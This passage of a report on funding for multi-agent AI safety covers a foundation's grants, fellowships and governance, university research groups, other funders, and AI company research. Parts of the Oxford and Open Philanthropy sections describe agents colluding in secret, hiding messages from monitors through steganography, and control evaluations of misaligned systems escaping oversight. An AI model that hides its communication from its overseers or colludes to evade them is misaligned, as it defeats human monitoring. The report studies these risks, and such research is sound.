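| Spending | 92 | 2,345 | 1,732 |
| Grants within spending | 13 | 1,812 | 1,028 |
| Staff costs within spending | 41 | 165 | 382 |
| Events within spending | 2 | 148 | 250 |
| Cash at the end of the period | 201 | 3,606 | 3,964 |
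| Reserves at the end of the period | 2,459 | 2,085 | 2,721 |
| Average number of employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The foundation spent £4.17 million (about $5.2 million) over the whole two and a half years, against donations of about $8.4 million. The increase from 2022 to 2023 was less dramatic than it looks, because the first period was short and almost all of the 2022 income was money the foundation was entitled to but had not yet received. It ended 2022 with only £201,436 in the bank.

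The gap between cash and reserves in the later years probably arises because the foundation normally counts a grant as spending when it makes the offer, even if the university receives the money later. At the end of 2023 its liabilities included £1.53 million of accruals and deferred income, most of which was probably grants awaiting payment. The £1.81 million of grants in 2023 therefore reflects what the foundation decided to fund that year and is a poor measure of how much research took place.

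Accounts for 2025 are not yet available and are due by the end of October 2026. The register data in OpenCharities' *Cooperative AI Foundation* end with 2024.

Staff costs more than doubled in 2024, although the average number of employees rose only from five to six. Much of the increase is due to the timing of staff changes. The chief operating officer left in May 2023 and the new managing director arrived that November, so the foundation paid one fewer senior salary for half of 2023. In 2024 it also hired one person for grants and events and another for policy and partnerships.

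The team has since grown, and in late 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's website listed eleven staff. They included a research director, three research analysts, and an associate director who divides her time between research and grants. The other six work on management, events, policy, communications and administration, so at most five of the eleven do research. The foundation also funds a larger group of people at universities, who are not included in this count.

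### Who received the 2024 grants

The 2024 accounts list every recipient. The purposes in the table come mainly from the foundation's descriptions of its grants.

| Recipient, 2024 | £ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PhD fellowships | 278,142 | First round of fellows |
| University of Michigan | 276,001 | Measuring how cooperative competing AI systems are |
| University of Washington | 233,416 | How cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents |
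| Harvard University | 169,401 | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| MATS Research | 54,544 | Support for early-career researchers |
| Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems | 14,533 | Support for early-career researchers |
| MLChallenges and conference attendance | 2,201 | Small payments |
| Total | 1,028,238 | |

Grants made up 59% of the foundation's spending, staff 22% and events 14%. The events included a four-day summer school for 46 junior researchers and a retreat for 38 senior ones, both in Santa Cruz, California. Other overheads were £19,806 after a currency gain of £38,918 offset most of them. Staff cost 37p for every pound of grants, up from 9p in 2023, but this ratio isn't a fair measure of overheads because the staff also run events and do research.

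The Michigan and Washington projects both study AI agents whose interests partly conflict, so they clearly belong to multi-agent safety. Together they received £509,417, or 29% of what the foundation spent. The Harvard project uses AI to help people negotiate. It could do a lot of good, but it is cooperative AI in the broad sense and does little to protect anyone from conflict between AI systems. None of the three projects is mainly about threats or commitment between AI systems, which are the central problems in Clifton's agenda.

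The mix was similar in 2023, when the largest awards went to Stanford (£392,695), Carnegie Mellon (£308,855) and Harvard (£293,158). The Stanford project studies how people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another, and one of the two Harvard projects studies how to combine many people's preferences into the behavior of one system. Only the Carnegie Mellon grant, which funds the laboratory, has the stated aim of avoiding catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems.

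### Three awards from 350 applications

For 2024, the foundation planned up to £1.57 million of new research funding, including fellowships, if enough good proposals arrived. It ran an open call with four deadlines between January and October, and funded fewer than 1% of applications, awarding £657,000 to three projects. These appear to be the awards to Michigan, Washington and Harvard, which the accounts value at slightly more, probably because of exchange rates. Another two projects, worth about £170,000, were awaiting revisions at the end of the year.

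The call used less than half of its budget, while the foundation's reserves rose to £2.72 million. That was about 18 times the minimum the foundation aims to hold, which is three months of operating costs, or £150,000 by its own estimate. The trustees called the reserves "way in excess of its reserve policy".

In December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* that a large majority of the proposals were out of scope and that many of the rest did not match its priorities. The staff blamed their own communication, since they had deliberately described the scope in broad terms and applicants had not understood what they meant by cooperative AI. The 350 proposals are therefore a poor measure of demand. If, say, 80% were out of scope and half of the remainder were a bad match, only 35 serious candidates would be left, and three awards would mean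 a success rate of about 9%, rather than under 1%.

Despite the shortage of good proposals, the foundation's PhD fellowship, which opened in the same year, attracted 150 applications. In a first screening, the foundation judged 30% of them, about 45, to be both relevant and of high quality. The shortage seems to have been of established researchers with a suitable project ready to go. This was partly because the foundation had already funded the researchers it would most naturally have supported in 2024. In 2023 it had awarded £1.81 million, well above its target of $1.18 million, mostly to well-known groups, and several of those grants ran until 2025.

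There is also good evidence that the bar was high. The foundation accepted no proposal in its original form. One of the three successful applicants had revised theirs, and the other two had to meet conditions. Staff also rejected several proposals they thought promising and encouraged the applicants to try again, but none did. An academic who has worked for weeks on a full proposal may not want to spend several more on a second attempt with poor odds. A funder with more patience or a lower bar might have got more research from the same applications, but there is no way to tell how good it would have been.

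Delay explains less of the drop from dozens of awards to three. From the third round onwards, the foundation had two committee stages, which each added about a week, and it's hard to see how two weeks would have had such a large effect. The trustees also took back some control over spending. In 2023 the executive team could approve grants of up to £200,000 without them, but in 2024 the limit was £50,000, so all three awards would have needed the trustees' approval.

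The process took a lot of time and money, though. Staff wrote detailed feedback even for applicants with no real chance, some of whom took it as an invitation to resubmit. The foundation hired outside reviewers and relied on senior academics who mostly volunteered their time. If each application took four hours of work on average, 350 would take 1,400 hours, or most of one person's working year, at a charity with six employees.

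Most plausibly, the foundation had few proposals it wanted, held them to a demanding standard, and had too few technical staff to help applicants meet it. More money would not have directly solved any of these problems, though it could have paid for more reviewers. The foundation expected technical staff to remain a constraint in the first half of 2025, but planned to improve the programme "not by adding resources but by re-prioritisation". That seems overcautious given its £2.7 million in reserve, unless suitable reviewers were very hard to find.

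The Center on Long-Term Risk, like the Cooperative AI Foundation, was receiving money faster than it could find people to spend it on. Together the two charities spent £4.1 million in 2024 and ended the year with about £6.5 million in cash, of which the foundation owed £1.3 million.

### The redesign for 2025

The foundation replaced the single full application with two stages. Applicants first sent a short outline, and only those with the best outlines could submit a full proposal, which they could then revise in response to reviewers' comments. The new call listed specific research areas, with priority for evaluations of AI systems' cooperation-related capabilities and of their tendencies. The foundation's staff took over decisions from outside advisers, although the trustees still had the final say on larger grants. The foundation planned to hold two rounds a year instead of four.

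A new early-career track offered up to £100,000 for one person's project lasting up to a year. For standard grants, Caltech's notice to its researchers, *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, gives a minimum of £10,000, no upper limit and a maximum length of two years.

The staff also decided to reject weak-looking applications earlier, accepting that they would lose some good ones. They argued that a funder's impact depends more on how many good projects it makes happen than on how many it misses. But with a fixed set of applications, every good project rejected by mistake is one fewer to fund. The argument therefore works only if the staff use the time saved on outreach and feedback, and attract or improve more proposals than they lose through quicker screening. They intended to do this, but the foundation did not expect to have the staff to expand outreach until the second half of the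 year.

The early results are encouraging in number and modest in size. On 22 July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed five recent grants. One was the Harvard award already in the 2024 accounts, and another, to New York University, was also for a project that began in 2024. The remaining three are the clearest candidates for grants made under the new system:

| Recipient | Amount | Subject |
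|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 Swedish kronor (about £49,000) | Measuring AI systems' capacity for coercion |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 Swedish kronor (about £29,000) | Risks to international security from interacting AI agents |

The foundation had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not yet published. That would give up to seven in about half a year, compared with three in the whole of 2024. But the three known awards total only about £150,000, less than a quarter of the 2024 total. The subjects have also changed. Spite and coercion are much closer to AI conflict research than most of what the foundation had funded before, which suggests that the narrower call attracted a different kind of proposal, though not many large ones.

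The foundation does not seem to have kept to its plan of two rounds a year. The first deadline was 18 January 2025, and in late 2025 the foundation's website still listed that date for its closed research call. Its next large call, in June 2026, was for the $10 million fund it shares with several partners. Two-stage applications may well have produced better proposals, but one round is not enough evidence to tell whether they solved the problem of unspent money.

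### The PhD fellowship

The fellowship was the foundation's largest item of grant spending in 2024. Of the 150 applicants, 16 received an offer. Eight became "scholars" with full funding, and eight became "affiliates", who received other benefits but not full funding. If nearly all of the £278,142 was for the scholars, each cost about £35,000.

Funding doctoral students may be one of the better uses of the money in a field with so few specialists, because each student works on the subject for several years and may go on to supervise others. But the funding adds a researcher to the field only if, without it, the student could not have afforded a PhD or would have chosen another topic.

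The terms have since become much less generous. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* page, the third round, with a deadline of 20 December 2026, pays no tuition fees or living stipend. Fellows receive $7,000 a year for conferences and computing power, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and travel to the foundation's events. Each fellow costs about a sixth as much as scholars did before, so the same budget could support more students. But almost all of them will need another source of income, and the fellowship can no longer bring in people who would otherwise be unable to start a PhD. It can still influence what students study, because the foundation will consider only work on multi-agent or cooperation problems and gives lower priority to settings in which all the agents share the same goal.

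The change would make sense for a charity near the end of its funding, but equally for one that wants to support more people or has found that good students usually have stipends already. Whatever the reason, the number of fellows will no longer be comparable between rounds, because the foundation paid for the studies of eight of the sixteen fellows in the first round and would pay for none in 2027.

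### One funder and a changing board

Macroscopic's instalment made up 99% of the foundation's income in 2023 and practically all of it in 2024. The rest came from events and small items. Losing this donor would threaten the foundation, though not immediately. Its reserves would last about 19 months at the 2024 rate of spending, and if it stopped making grants, they would cover staff, events and other costs for almost four years. The risk is greater for the field, because a cut would affect universities that depend on the foundation's grants well before the foundation had to close.

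Three of the five original trustees have left the board. Amodei resigned in March 2025. In May, Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair, though Dafoe remained a trustee. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, joined the same month. Donnelly left on 6 June, and Clifton joined that day. Thore Graepel, a multi-agent researcher at Google DeepMind, joined in October, and Horvitz has since been removed from the register. Of the five current trustees, Dafoe and Graepel work for Google DeepMind, and Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. Only Hadfield and Tang work for neither the funder nor a leading AI company.

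These links have advantages. Google DeepMind's researchers helped to found the field, and a trustee who works for the funder can explain to his colleagues there why unspent money is accumulating. But Clifton now helps to govern a charity that relies on his employer's funding, and until January 2025 he ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, which received one of the foundation's grants that year. The trustees decide on grants of that size. The published list does not date the award, so it is unclear whether Clifton was on the board at the time or took part in the decision. He would normally be expected to stand aside. The grant is also easy to count three times, as part of Macroscopic's commitment, the foundation's spending and the center's income.

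The foundation's advisers, who review its shortlists and can make their own recommendations, similarly overlap with its grantees. Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques all led or helped to lead projects that it funded. Their grants date from 2023 or earlier, and the foundation began to appoint official advisers only in 2024. The overlap therefore looks more like a shortage of experts than favouritism, because in such a small field the people best able to judge a proposal are often those who would otherwise have written it.

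In 2026 the trustees decided that the foundation needed its first chief executive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, offered a salary of £90,000 to £140,000 and listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reported in September that Brigit Goebelbecker had been appointed. She comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where she worked on strategy while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. She starts in October 2026, when Macroscopic's four-year commitment will be in its last months or already over.

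## University groups and grants from other funders, 2021 to 2025

The Cooperative AI Foundation announced its first major grant, $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. It said its own donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), would give the laboratory another $3 million. The foundation's list of grants does not include the larger gift, so it covers only one-seventh of the laboratory's founding money.

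The $3 million gift may also explain most of the gap between the foundation's $15 million backing and the $11.4 million in its accounts. If the donor counted the gift towards the $15 million, only $600,000 would be unexplained. It is unclear from the announcement whether the donor did so.

### Game theory for agents that can read each other

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) aims to create a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. Its director, Vincent Conitzer, held professorships in computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke University until 2022, according to the university's *Vincent Conitzer* page.

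Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its theorems hold for AI agents because it makes no assumption about whether the players are people, companies or machines. But AI agents can be in situations that people almost never face. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) examines one in which an agent can give up some of its payoff to run another agent's program and learn what that agent will do.

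Suppose a buyer's agent can pay a seller's agent in advance, with no contract and no prospect of further business. If the buyer's agent refuses, neither firm gains anything. If it pays and the seller's agent delivers, each firm gains $1 million. If the seller's agent keeps the money and delivers nothing, the seller's firm gains $2 million and the buyer's firm loses $1 million. The seller does better by cheating, so the buyer should refuse, and both firms miss a profitable deal.

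Now suppose the buyer can first run a copy of the seller's program for $100,000. The seller would always deliver if the buyer always ran this test, making it a waste of money, but would always cheat if the buyer never ran it. The arrangement is stable when the buyer tests half the time and otherwise pays on trust, and the seller delivers 90% of the time. Cheating then brings the seller $2 million when the buyer doesn't test and nothing when it does, for an average of $1 million, the same as delivering. The buyer averages $800,000 whether it tests or trusts. In general, if the test costs c million dollars, the seller cheats with probability c and the buyer gains an average of 1 − 2c million dollars, so testing can support trade only if it costs less than $500,000.

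But mutual distrust is also stable. If the seller always cheats, the test only adds a cost, and the buyer should still refuse. The ability to simulate makes trust possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it. The paper also gives examples beyond trust games in which simulation has different effects.

Simulation can also change how the simulated agent reasons. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) explains that an agent may be unable to tell a simulation from the real situation if the simulation resembles its usual environment. A seller's agent that can't tell has a reason to deliver, because the buyer may be watching its decision in a simulation.

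Suppose the two purchasing agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma are copies, running the same program on the same information. They will make the same choice, so either both wait and each firm loses $1 million, or both pay and each firm loses $2 million. This suggests that they should wait. But neither agent's choice causes the other's, and paying saves a firm $1 million whatever the other agent does, which suggests that each should pay. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which argument is right.

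It is unclear how often real agents will meet these conditions. A company may refuse to show a competitor its agent's code, and two agents built on the same model may have different instructions and information. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* also cautions that its results don't imply that AI agents will behave as game theory predicts. In his Future of Life Institute profile, Conitzer writes that many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even the formation of beliefs start to fall short in this research. Still, of the university groups described here, FOCAL is the closest to Clifton's agenda, which listed agents' transparency to one another as an unexplored avenue.

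### FOCAL's staff and present funders

The laboratory first advertised for a postdoctoral fellow and encouraged doctoral students to apply. Conitzer is not a full-time member, since Carnegie Mellon University also lists him as a professor at Oxford and head of technical AI engagement at its Institute for Ethics in AI. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Caspar Oesterheld* lists Oesterheld as a doctoral student and the laboratory's assistant director. He has since finished his doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He works there on improving models' reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can verify, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld* page. Another doctoral student, Emanuel Tewolde, is listed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

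FOCAL's $3.5 million in founding money would pay for five to seven students or postdoctoral researchers if it was meant to last five years and each person cost $100,000 to $150,000 a year with university overheads. Both assumptions are guesses, but even a generous estimate would make FOCAL a small research group. Oesterheld's move was therefore a real loss to the laboratory, though not to AI safety as a whole.

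In both *CoopEval* (2026) and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), FOCAL's Conitzer and Tewolde thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic and the *donor-advised fund* of the investor Jaan Tallinn, an account at the charity Founders Pledge from which he recommends grants. Two of the three funders have supported the group from the start. The foundation's $500,000 grant was due to end in 2025. The acknowledgements don't prove that the foundation renewed it, because a paper can appear a year or more after the work it describes.

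### The Oxford group

The foundation's other early grant, of £166,370, allowed Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford to hire Christian Schroeder de Witt as its first postdoctoral researcher. At the time he worked mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning and on how people and AI systems interact. He now leads the Oxford Witt Lab, which specialises in *multi-agent security*, the protection of systems of interacting agents against attack, manipulation and secret collusion.

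One of its problems is steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. Two AI agents might appear to discuss delivery dates while using their choice of words to fix prices, and a company that read every message might not notice. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, in its profile *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, credits him with solving a 25-year-old problem in perfectly secure steganography, which leaves no statistical trace for a monitor to find. If agents learn to communicate this way, better monitoring won't be enough. His project for Schmidt Sciences therefore aims to establish what can be detected in theory and to design systems that remain safe when detection fails.

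He won three fellowships for this work in 2025. The largest, from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British government funding agency, is worth about £2.26 million over five years. It funds a project that the University of Oxford lists as *Foundations of Systemic Alignment and Introspection for Trustworthy Multi-Agent AI*. Schmidt Sciences gave $500,000 over three years, and a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship supports work on multi-agent security until 2030. The group put its total funding for the year at more than £3.5 million, about 21 times the 2021 grant. Subtracting the EPSRC and Schmidt awards leaves roughly £0.9 million for the academy's fellowship and other grants.

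Hardly any of this money could have paid for research by the end of 2025. The University of Oxford's *Christian Schroeder de Witt* page still listed him as an "incoming" EPSRC fellow, and that fellowship averages about £450,000 a year. In February 2026, the university advertised two postdoctoral posts with salaries of £39,424 to £47,779. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is funding one of them until the end of 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026). Its holder will test agents for covert communication, collusion and other failures that are hard to detect. Schmidt money will fund the other post for 24 months, and its holder will develop the underlying security theory (University of Oxford, 2026).

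The Cooperative AI Foundation could reasonably count this as a success, because it supported a young researcher who later raised large sums, mostly from funders outside its own circle. But the later awards don't show how much the first one mattered, and he might have done equally well in another postdoctoral post. The subject has also changed to secret collusion, in which agents cooperate too well, at the expense of people. The large increase in funding therefore added little directly to work on threats and failed bargaining.

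Adding up staff lists across organisations can count the same person several times. Chandler Smith, for example, is an Oxford doctoral student whom Schroeder de Witt helps to supervise. Foresight Institute's *Chandler Smith* profile also describes him as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, a research analyst at the Cooperative AI Foundation and an affiliate of an Oxford institute for AI governance. He holds one of the foundation's PhD scholarships and has received a Foresight grant.

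### Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas

Open Philanthropy had enough money to expand the field substantially. In early 2025 it published a *request for proposals*, a public call for grant applications on stated subjects, and expected to spend roughly $40 million on it within five months. That is more than eleven times FOCAL's founding money. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists 21 research areas, none of which is multi-agent safety.

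Two of the call's 21 areas are close to multi-agent safety. Control evaluations test whether misaligned AI systems could collude to escape human oversight, and work on encoded reasoning includes messages between language models with hidden meanings. Both were among the funder's eight favourite areas, and both suit a group like Schroeder de Witt's. But the usual worry in both is that one developer's systems will act together against that developer. The other 19 areas deal mainly with understanding, testing or correcting individual models. In Critch and Krueger's terms, the call was mostly about one person or organisation delegating to AI.

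Open Philanthropy accepted proposals outside its 21 research areas but gave priority to work within them. The list included conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, but as one of three areas held to a higher bar. A proposal about threats between two companies' agents would therefore have struggled to get funded. Open Philanthropy wrote that its choices leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, and it didn't claim that the list ranked the most important problems. Such a leaning disadvantages small fields, because a funder without specialists in a subject is less likely to ask for work on it, and so fewer people become specialists.

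Absence from the list didn't rule out funding. Open Philanthropy pays for the Oxford post and has supported the Center on Long-Term Risk. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), a paper on cooperation among AI agents, also includes an acknowledgement of Coefficient Giving from Perrault, one of its authors. These cases show some interest in the subject but don't amount to a funding programme.

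### Funders that named the subject

The Foresight Institute explicitly asks for multi-agent security work in its *Request for Proposals*. It seeks ways to prevent collusion and manipulation, agents that can negotiate and enforce mutually beneficial deals, and tools for group decisions. The work on negotiating agents includes credible commitment, which is central to Clifton's agenda. But the institute prefers prototypes to purely theoretical work and limits overheads to 10% of direct research costs, which some universities may find too low.

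It awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, with most grants between $10,000 and a little over $300,000. It lists eight grantees under multi-agent security without giving individual amounts. Eight grants within that range could total anywhere from $80,000 to about $2.4 million. Its past projects include a method for detecting collusion in large populations of agents, a simulator of conflict and cooperation between AI systems, and doctoral research on multi-agent safety at Oxford. Another project produced game environments intended for both safety and capabilities research, so the funding under this heading doesn't go entirely to safety.

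The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, supported two relevant projects in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the Institute for Decentralized AI, for work on overseeing networks of agents, and the University of Toronto, for a study of how sanctions regulate groups of language models. They were two of 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million. Equal shares would give the two about $900,000 together, but the actual awards may have been quite different.

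The Survival and Flourishing Fund's contribution is harder to assess because the fund mostly supports whole organisations. Only part of its 2025 grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk could have gone to conflict research. *CoopEval* lists the fund among the supporters of three of its other authors but gives no amount.

### Which grants count

A grant counts as multi-agent safety in the table if its title or stated purpose concerns harm, conflict or cooperation among several AI systems. The word "agent" alone isn't enough. A dash means there is no separate figure.

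| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Dates | Multi-agent safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | FOCAL, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | Yes |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) | FOCAL, Carnegie Mellon | $3 million | Announced with the grant above | Yes |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Foerster's laboratory, Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 | Yes |
| EPSRC | Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £2.26 million | Five years, awarded 2025 | Yes |
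| Schmidt Sciences | Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | $500,000 | Three years, awarded 2025 | Yes |
| Royal Academy of Engineering and others | Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | About £0.9 million, by subtraction | Awarded 2025 | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy | One postdoctoral post, Oxford | – (may be in the row above) | Until December 2027 | Yes |
| AI Safety Fund | Institute for Decentralized AI; University of Toronto | Part of $5 million | 2025 | Yes |
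| Foresight Institute | Eight named grantees | Usually $10,000 to $300,000 each | Various | Mostly |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Center on Long-Term Risk | $200,000 | 2025 | Partly |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Engineering department, Oxford | – | 2025 | Borderline |
| Coefficient Giving | Waterloo and Carleton universities | $412,500 | Two years, awarded 2025 | Not counted |

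The rule is hard to apply to the last two rows. In a project described by the University of Oxford (2025), many household or industrial devices use multi-agent reinforcement learning to adjust their electricity demand. A British research agency is funding work on safety guarantees, without which grid operators won't adopt the method. A blackout caused by the devices' combined behavior would count as a multi-agent harm. But the project also resembles conventional engineering of a system whose parts share a goal, and it has little to do with bargaining between rivals.

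The Canadian grant falls outside the definition because it has no stated focus on how agents interact. According to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), it aims to make "agentic systems" safer and more reliable, a goal that also applies to a single agent working alone. A looser definition would bring in a large part of current AI safety research, since so much of it now involves agents.

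The awards total between $9 million and $11 million, excluding the Cooperative AI Foundation's own grants and the last three rows. This assumes equal shares from the AI Safety Fund, the full range for Foresight and $1.33 to the pound. At least 70% of the money went to Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, and more than half came from awards made in 2025. The total is a minimum because it doesn't cover the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, or the UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants. Some awards run until about 2030, so the total does not represent spending for 2021 to 2025.

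### What grant databases miss

A search of funders' databases for "multi-agent" would find only some of these awards. FOCAL's $3 million appears in an announcement by a different charity, and the job funded by Open Philanthropy appears in an Oxford job advertisement. Grants for an organisation's general support have no research topic to search for. Open Philanthropy's change of name also makes searching harder, because the Oxford advertisement still used the old name two months after Waterloo had thanked "Coefficient Giving".

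Acknowledgements in papers fill some of the gaps. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of collusion among AI agents, acknowledges Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme and lists six research grants from the US National Science Foundation. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) acknowledges project funding from the Foresight Institute, computing resources from IBM, and support from public funders in Canada and Germany. But acknowledgements rarely give amounts, and a government grant that paid one author's salary may have had a different purpose. Counting all six American grants as funding for multi-agent safety would probably greatly overstate US spending on it.

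Many funders can support the same paper. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) lists nine companies, charities and programmes and two US military research bodies in its acknowledgements. If each counted the paper among its results, it would be counted eleven times. Its contributors include researchers from a University of Washington group that the Cooperative AI Foundation has funded. The same donor can also give through several channels. Tallinn gives to FOCAL through Founders Pledge and also helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences makes its own grants and contributes to the AI Safety Fund.

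## Multi-agent researchers at the leading AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Grant records also leave out researchers whom AI companies pay from their own budgets. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ people who study how AI agents interact, at salaries that the charities in this field would struggle to match. It is hard to tell how many work on safety, because companies also have commercial reasons to want agents that cooperate well. In 2024, a systematic search of the three companies' safety papers found none that was mainly about multi-agent safety.

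### No papers out of 80

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They searched the companies' websites by hand and wrote a program to search a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers on how to build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

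| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
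| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% |

The count of zero for multi-agent safety is a little too low. The search missed some relevant Google DeepMind papers because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to them, or the title lacked the search terms. Delaney and colleagues cite four such papers from the period. Adding them would give 4 out of 84, or about 5%, slightly more than the share for honesty or power-seeking. But a looser search would presumably have found more papers in the other categories too, so 5% isn't a reliable estimate. The count also leaves out unpublished research, which may be substantial at companies that compete with each other.

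Delaney and colleagues didn't expect the companies' incentives to improve much. Blame is harder to assign when harm comes from the interaction of several companies' systems than when one system fails on its own, so each company has less reason to fear for its reputation and governments find it harder to write effective rules. Testing the systems together would require competitors to cooperate, which might raise antitrust concerns. The main incentive to do the research was that customers will want agents that deal well with other agents. Delaney and colleagues concluded that progress might be slow without outside money.

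The forecast was reasonable, but in 2026 two of the three companies did more than it implied. Anthropic published experiments on what goes wrong in groups of its own agents, and Google DeepMind joined several other funders in the $10 million call for outside research. The count also ended before OpenAI began recruiting for a dedicated multi-agent team, so it is a poor guide to the companies' research today.

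### Google DeepMind's multi-agent researchers

Google DeepMind has the closest ties to cooperative AI. At least four of the eight people who wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in 2020 were working there in late 2025. At that time, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel among its trustees and Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo among its advisers. Individual researchers are easier to track than teams at the company, which merged with Google Brain, another Google laboratory, in April 2023.

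In 2024 the company had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent". According to Delaney and colleagues, it did not describe its work in terms of safety or large-scale risks, though some of that work was probably relevant to both.

DeepMind researchers released Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments, in 2021 and later expanded it. It tests how trained agents behave with partners they did not meet in training, including whether they cooperate. An agent that learns to cooperate perfectly with copies of itself can still fail to cooperate with unfamiliar agents, or exploit them. Concordia, which DeepMind released later, simulates social situations for agents built on language models and provided the setting for a contest in cooperation. Both tools serve capability as well as safety, whatever their designers intended. A safety researcher could use either one to find agents that exploit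 others, and a product team could use it to choose the agent that gets the best deals.

### General ability from a network of lesser systems

In December 2025, five of the company's researchers made a stronger argument for multi-agent safety in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that AGI will be a single system, which its developer can test and correct before release. The researchers argue that it may instead first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that together have general ability, though none has it alone.

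Their main reason is cost. In an invented example, a general model can do any office task for $10, while ten specialists can each do a tenth of the tasks for $1 per task. A program that sends every task to the right specialist gives the office the same abilities at a tenth of the price. Businesses would have good reason to buy such a network, and it would grow without anyone deciding to build a general system.

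The network can do only what at least one of its members can do, until agents divide a task between them and it gains new abilities. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that no member could write alone. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent assembles the result. Common communication standards make such combinations easier, and Anthropic has already introduced the Model Context Protocol and Google has introduced Agent2Agent.

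The danger is that nobody would be responsible for the network as a whole. Its abilities might increase gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator, and people might not notice for a while. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects.

By that test, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes Anthropic's tests of its Claude Opus 5.5 model, in which most of the improvement came from using ten agents instead of one. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty in two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. In September OpenAI said that 10,000 of its agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together. But Noam Brown, the public face of its multi-agent research, attributed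 less than 10% of the success to the use of many agents and said that the company had simply trained a very powerful model. In both cases the extra agents seem mostly to have saved time. However, researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found a task that a team finished and a single agent never did, even with plenty of time and resources. The patchwork hypothesis depends on results like this, but this one covers only a single task.

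None of this tests the hypothesis very directly, because the Anthropic and OpenAI groups ran on one company's powerful model and were not a market of cheap specialists. The hypothesis also matters less if single models acquire the missing skills before such a market develops. Still, the case for research doesn't depend on AGI, because agents well below that level can collude or fail to coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues intend their safeguards to help with those problems too.

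They propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets where agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each layer failed in 10% of cases, all four would fail together in one case in 10,000 if the failures were independent, but in one case in ten if a single weakness caused them all. Agents built on the same model may well share a weakness, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten.

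The market rules include keeping agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and having people check what agents do before it affects the outside world. This would be hard to achieve, because a company that wants its agents to buy and sell for customers has little reason to seal them off. In an earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and others classified agent markets by whether somebody had designed them and by how freely they could interact with the human economy. They treated an unplanned and fully open market as the default, and noted that it would amount to AI agents joining the existing economy.

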